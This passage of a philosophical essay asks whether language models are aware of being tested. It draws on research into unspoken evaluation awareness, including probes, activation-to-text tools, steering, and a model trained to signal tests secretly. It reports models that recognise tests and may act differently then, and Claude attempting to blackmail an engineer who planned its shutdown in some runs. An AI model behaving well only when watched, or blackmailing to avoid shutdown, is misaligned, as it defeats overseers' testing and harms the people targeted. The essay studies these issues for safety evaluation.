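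A model may fail to use words that are in its text. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team, gave a model sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the beginning always meant "river" at the end, with a varying number of other words in between. According to Dehaene and Naccache, preliminary results indicate that disabling the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were next to each other. The first word was in the text in both cases. So a model could suggest an almond cake even when the guest's allergy is mentioned in its text.

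## When a machine can be said to be aware of a fact

Companies that make language models put them in staged situations to find out how they would behave in real ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, another version of the blackmail test, an engineer plans to shut Claude down. Recent versions of Claude sometimes write in their reasoning that this looks like a test. In other runs, Claude does not blackmail the engineer and writes nothing about tests. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that puts activations into words, and in runs like these it has produced sentences like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

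If the tool is right, was Claude aware that it was in a test? The answer matters to testers because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not behave well in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception. But someone who calls a model aware when it has not said it is being tested could be making any of five claims, which need different evidence.

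| Claim about the silent model | What would support it | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| It stores the information it needs to recognise a test | It gives the right answer when someone asks | Nearly everyone |
| That information is active now | Researchers can read it from the activations during the run | Rosenthal; Hacker, for being conscious of a fact |
| The information plays the role of a belief | It combines with goals and other information to guide what the model does | Anyone who equates awareness with knowledge and thinks knowledge requires belief |
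| It is widely available for reasoning and report | Changing it changes many kinds of output, including answers about the situation | Block, for access consciousness; Dehaene and Naccache |
| The model is phenomenally conscious of the fact | A theory of consciousness that covers machines, and evidence that the model meets its conditions | Peacocke, for conscious thoughts |

Awareness is factive, meaning that one can be aware only of what is true, so a model can be aware that it is being tested only if it is. A model that took every conversation for a test would be right whenever someone tested it, but only by coincidence, because it would believe the same thing when talking to real users. How a model responds to real users therefore also matters in judging whether it is aware of being tested.

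### What a model mentions and what it can tell

A model's weights normally cannot store the fact that a particular conversation is a test, because training fixed them before the conversation began. But they can store information about what tests tend to look like, which the model can apply to the text of the conversation.

Researchers usually measure "evaluation awareness" by having another language model read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and flag any remark about being in a test. This counts only recognition that the model puts into words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading the count can be. The UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude and found that Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test 11.0 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only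 2.3 per cent. But when testers asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified a test 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time.

These answers are good evidence that Opus 4.6 stores more of the knowledge needed to recognise a test. They are weaker evidence about whether that knowledge was active during the test, since the model may have recognised the test only when asked, just as a question about nuts would have reminded the cook.

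When a model says in some tests that it is being tested, testers sometimes infer that it also recognised similar tests without saying so. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic notes that the model often mentioned being in a test in three families of extreme scenarios. Because the scenarios within each family were so similar, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the tests in which it made no such remark. This inference is a sensible reason to distrust the results, but it does not measure unspoken awareness.

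Even when a model says it is being tested, its awareness is hard to measure. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, had a judge model score answers from 0, for no sign of awareness, to 3, for changing strategy because of the test. The answers came from copies of Olmo3-32B taken at several stages of its training. The share scoring above 0 rose from 0.9 per cent in the earliest copy to 6.1 per cent in the last, but the number scoring 2 or 3 fell from about 16 in 3,000 to 4. Almost all the later answers above 0 scored only 1, for weak or ambiguous signs.

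### Reading recognition from activations

Heidari and colleagues built a probe to detect when models recognise that they are being tested but don't mention it. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an evaluator. They then gave six open models questions from an honesty benchmark and messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. In each model's best layer, the probe ranked a benchmark question as more test-like than a real message in over 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Choosing the best layer slightly inflates this result. The benchmark questions and real messages also differ in topic, style and length, although the paired prompts used to build the probe did not.

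The probe's score for a question poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation between them never reached 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The models rarely mentioned tests, which limits how high this correlation can be. If a share p of answers scores above 0 for mentioning a test, even a probe that ranks all of these above all the others reaches a correlation of only about √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.38 when p is 5 per cent. But in the model with the highest correlation, a direction chosen at random reached 0.13, so the relation is weak even allowing for this limit.

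The sentence about a constructed scenario came from a tool that works differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A description is judged by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code, 16 per cent of the descriptions showed signs that Claude had recognised a test, though it never mentioned one. The figure was 26 per cent for problems from a popular coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent for real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

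The low figure for real conversations suggests that the signs do not appear indiscriminately, and that if they reflect recognition at all, the model has some ability to tell tests from real use. On Silva's definition, a true representation counts as awareness only if it comes from such an ability.

But the descriptions can be wrong. For a line of verse about a carrot, the tool's description wrongly included the words "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. That error is easy to check against the text, but a claim about what the model had recognised is much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they have no ground truth for such claims, because a model's beliefs are unobservable. They relied on indirect checks and found, among other things, that signs of recognition became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. They also tried the tool on a model that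 Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 per cent without it. The descriptions evidently contain some real information, but a single description is weak evidence.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing ground truth by building a model that would give a coded signal when it recognized a test. They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the copy from mentioning tests or the sign in its reasoning. Its activations before the sign appeared should then show whether it was about to produce it. The researchers tried probes, the Jacobian lens and "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions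 about another model's activations. On four sets of prompts, the best versions had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively, where 0.5 is chance, and none did well on all four.

In one set of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97. A probe could do very well on these problems by detecting the first word, so its apparent success doesn't show that it detected anything about tests.

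It is less clear that the sign itself indicates awareness of a test. The model gave it for 99.7 per cent of questions in a multiple-choice exam but for only 5 per cent of requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. The look of an exam question therefore seems to matter more than evidence that someone is checking the model's conduct. The sign is still linked to tests, because telling the model that it was not in a test reduced the rate to below 1 per cent everywhere. But in scenarios like the one with the engineer, the model hardly ever gave the sign, even when the instructions stated that it was in a test, so the sign provides no ground truth for those scenarios. The researchers had also built their tools on the original Qwen model before applying them to the retrained copy, and the retraining may have made its activations harder to read.

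### When active information amounts to a belief

Suppose the concept "test" is active in the silent model. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why this would not yet show what the model believes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition. Similarly, "test" might be active because the model judges that this is a test, because it is considering whether this is a test, or because it is about to run a software test in a coding task.

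Chalmers proposes "thought logging", or keeping a running list of a system's attitudes, as a long-term goal for researchers. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A log for the silent model would have to distinguish "Judgement: this is a test" from "Supposition: this is a test". No current method can do this reliably. A model's written reasoning can't replace such a log because it often omits or misstates what led to the answer.

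Philosophers usually try to explain a state's content by what the state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Chalmers gives an example with evidence of both. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found that a probe could read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activations so that the probe read "white" instead of "black", the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square. Together, these results are better evidence that the network represents the board than either would be alone.

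Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Applied to a representation of being in a test, they ask for roughly the following:

- **Accuracy:** it is generally right about which conversations are tests.
- **Coherence:** it fits with what else the model represents, so that the model does not also treat the engineer's threat as real.
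- **Uniformity:** the same representation does this work in exams, coding tasks and conversations.
- **Use:** what the model does depends on it.

They argue that accuracy alone is not enough, and neither is coherence, because many structures in a network will be nearly coherent by accident. Uniformity is useful because it would let researchers find out what a model believes about subjects their probe was not trained on. The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The probe that Heidari and colleagues built from 16 pairs of prompts worked to some extent on benchmarks that were new to it. But when Donnelly and colleagues used a similar probe to predict their model's sign, it scored 0.93 on the reasoning problems and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, on real users' messages.

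Uniformity is also a demanding condition. Someone might recognise a driving test by the examiner's clipboard and a fire drill by the lack of smoke, and we would still say she believed both were tests even if different parts of her brain were involved. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief do not require internal representations, so their conditions are best read as a guide for researchers looking for such representations.

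### Whether changing the representation changes behaviour

Steering means strengthening or weakening a representation while a model is running. When Heidari and colleagues steered activations towards the evaluation side of their probe, the models mentioned tests more. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points out of 3 in one model, but by only about 0.2 in another.

Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers amplified a feature connected with the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. This talk did not show that Claude had gained a new belief about the bridge. Likewise, if a model starts to mention tests more often, that by itself is little evidence about what it believes. A change in how it responds to a test would be stronger evidence.

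*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering made models behave more as they do in tests, but didn't proportionally increase how often they mentioned a test. According to Hua, who has worked on a similar project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes gave misaligned responses more often when Anthropic's researchers suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in it. Sonnet 4.5 also began to attempt blackmail in some runs when Gurnee and colleagues removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its J-space.

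Other models react differently. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), found that steering some models towards test awareness made them carry out more harmful requests, while steering Qwen3 away from it made it carry out twice as many. Amelie Knecht and colleagues, in a study cited by Donnelly and colleagues, found that adding or removing remarks about tests in open models' written reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

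A real belief about being in a test need not always push behaviour the same way, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. Someone who realises that an alarm is only a drill may stroll to the exit, or hurry if she wants to impress the fire warden. Similarly, a model that believes it is in a test might refuse harmful requests more often if it is disposed to score well, or less often if it is disposed to help when no harm will result.

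These mixed results are therefore compatible with belief, but they could also arise if steering disrupted different models in different ways. The directions used for steering may contain more than the idea of a test. One direction in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* affected awareness and harmfulness together. Another raised or lowered awareness depending on which way the researchers steered, but it reduced harm at every strength, so greater awareness cannot explain the reduction.

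An experiment could separate the two explanations by applying the same steering after telling the model either that the examiners reward refusals or that they reward compliance. If steering strengthens the model's belief that it is being tested, the model should refuse more in the first case and comply more in the second. If steering only makes the model more cautious, it should refuse more in both.

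### Saying nothing and being unable to say

A model can say nothing about a test even though the information is fully available to it, like the spy who thinks about an address and refuses to give it. Or it might be more like the people in the masked-priming experiments, whose hands prepared to respond to a number they could not report. The words "fake" and "fictional" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space support the comparison with the spy, at least for that model, because the contents of the J-space can be used for many tasks. A probe that finds a difference somewhere in the activations does not show that the information can be used so widely.

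When a model says that it recognises a test, the statement may affect what it does next as well as reveal the recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that mentioning a test reinforces the change in behaviour that comes with recognising it. This is plausible because once "this may be a test" is in the text, the model can use it at every later step.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey planted concepts in a model's activations and tested whether it could identify them. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' summary of his result, models can sometimes do this. The method has an advantage over asking about tests, since the experimenter knows what he planted. In similar trials by Gurnee and colleagues, correct answers became much rarer after they disabled the attention components that copy J-space contents forward.

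A model can give the correct answer without reporting on its own state. Planting "bread" might simply make the model more likely to say "bread", just as amplifying the bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge. The trials with disabled components show that the answer depends on a particular pathway through the model, but a pathway can produce a word without the model detecting anything about itself.

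Even if a model could perfectly report concepts planted in its activations, it would be reporting facts about itself, whereas the fact that the silent model is being tested is about its situation. Dretske's lorry driver was aware that the road curved although he was unaware of his own perception of it. A model might likewise use the fact that it is in a test without being able to say that it is representing one. In Rosenthal's theory, the ability to represent one's own states matters to whether those states are conscious, which is a separate question from whether the model is aware of the test.

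### Knowing without being conscious

None of these experiments can show that there is something it is like for a model to recognise a test. Chalmers thinks that logging a system's conscious states would be harder than logging its thoughts. Researchers can define an attitude, such as a belief, by what it does, and then look for something that does it. But the physical and computational facts about a system seem to leave open whether it has any experience, so researchers would also need a theory that connects those facts to experience.

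Awareness of facts may not require experience. Silva (2023), in *New Directions for Awareness Research*, considers how to interpret claims that ChatGPT learns, admits its mistakes or recognises an improper request. On one view, these claims are metaphors. On another, sufficiently developed models will literally know and remember things as people do. Silva outlines a third, the emergent interpretation, on which such models could be aware of facts in the same sense as humans, whether or not they were conscious. He does not claim that current models have reached this point.

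Silva reaches this conclusion from the differences between being aware of a fact and being conscious of it. If people stay aware of facts while they sleep, awareness does not require consciousness at the time. However, everyone in his examples is conscious at other times. Someone can be a singer while silent, but only if she sings at other times. Similarly, the sleeping cook's awareness of the allergy does not show that something that is never conscious could be aware of it.

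Silva can fill this gap with his definition of awareness, which doesn't mention consciousness. But as the masked numbers showed, he still has to explain what makes a representation belong to a subject. In a language model, it isn't clear what the subject is, because the same weights may be running in a test and in thousands of real conversations at once. If anything is aware that this is a test, it must be more like the single run than the model as a whole.

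According to Silva, the philosopher Declan Smithies holds in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that a system without consciousness cannot be in a state as robust as knowledge. Blindsight seems to support this, since a patient who correctly guesses that a line is vertical has no conscious experience of the line and does not seem to know that it is vertical.

But the ordinary patient also lacks access to the information. Block's imaginary patient who prompts himself has access without visual experience, and Block describes him as knowing what is there. This suggests that the ordinary patient doesn't know because he lacks access. Smithies's supporters could answer that the self-prompting patient is still a conscious person with conscious thoughts. That is true, and it means there is no human example of a knower with no consciousness at all.

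If Smithies is right and the silent model is not conscious, it does not know that it is in a test. Littlejohn holds that awareness is knowledge, so on his view the model would not be aware of this either. Silva could accept Smithies's account of knowledge and still call the model aware, since he thinks awareness requires less than knowledge does.

### Living beings and their parts

Wittgenstein would have asked the more basic question of whether words like "aware" apply to such a system. In §281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he says we can describe something as seeing, conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or resembles and behaves like one. In §359 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. In §360 he considers the reply that a machine surely cannot think, and denies that this is an empirical claim. He says we describe only human beings and what is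 like them as thinking, though we also say it of dolls.

His point is that people learn to use these words in connection with a wide range of behaviour, not that machines will fail at some task. A student who realises that a stranger's questions are a test may slow down, glance at the stranger's notes, make a joke of it, or admit later that she had guessed. If she says nothing, her silence counts as keeping something to herself because of what else she does and could do. A language model produces only text and, in some tests, emails or commands, so there is less to distinguish a model that kept quiet about a test from one that never realised it was being tested.

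Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett also argue that only a whole person can believe or decide something, so it makes no sense to say that a brain does. On their view, it was the cook who forgot the allergy, not a region of her brain. It would be equally confused to say that a layer or an activation in a network suspects that the model is being tested. Researchers can accept this without giving up their results. In Kenny's terms, the model would have the ability, and the activations would be part of the ability's vehicle. The argument does not settle whether a model is the kind of thing that can be aware.

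Functionalists think a machine could have beliefs. They define a mental state by its typical causes, its effects and its relations to other states. Suppose signs of a test produce a state in an AI model, this state combines with the model's goals to make it more careful, and the state also leads the model to say "yes" when asked whether this is a test. A functionalist would say the model believes it is in a test, whatever the model is made of. Chalmers similarly objects that a concept of belief tied to the details of human psychology would exclude Martians who seemed to believe things just as we do.

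He also says researchers can avoid the dispute by speaking of "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This is useful for predicting what a model will do, and safety testers may need nothing more. But a Wittgensteinian can fairly object that it changes the subject, because when the guest's sister says that the cook was aware of the allergy, she means something that could not be true of a thermostat.

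Functionalists and Wittgensteinians both look at what a system does in varied circumstances, so neither would treat a single reading of its activations as decisive. Both could also question the remark by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that a model's beliefs are unobservable, because it makes belief sound like a hidden object that the right instrument might one day reveal. §281 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* allows us to call things conscious if they resemble living human beings, but it doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be.

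Suppose a model refuses to blackmail the engineer and, when asked later, says it had thought he was fictional. Suppose it also behaves differently in emails, code and conversation once someone convinces it that he is real. A functionalist would conclude that the model had been aware that it was being tested. A Wittgensteinian might agree that people would naturally call the model aware, but still ask whether they mean the same thing by "aware" as the sister does when she calls the cook aware.
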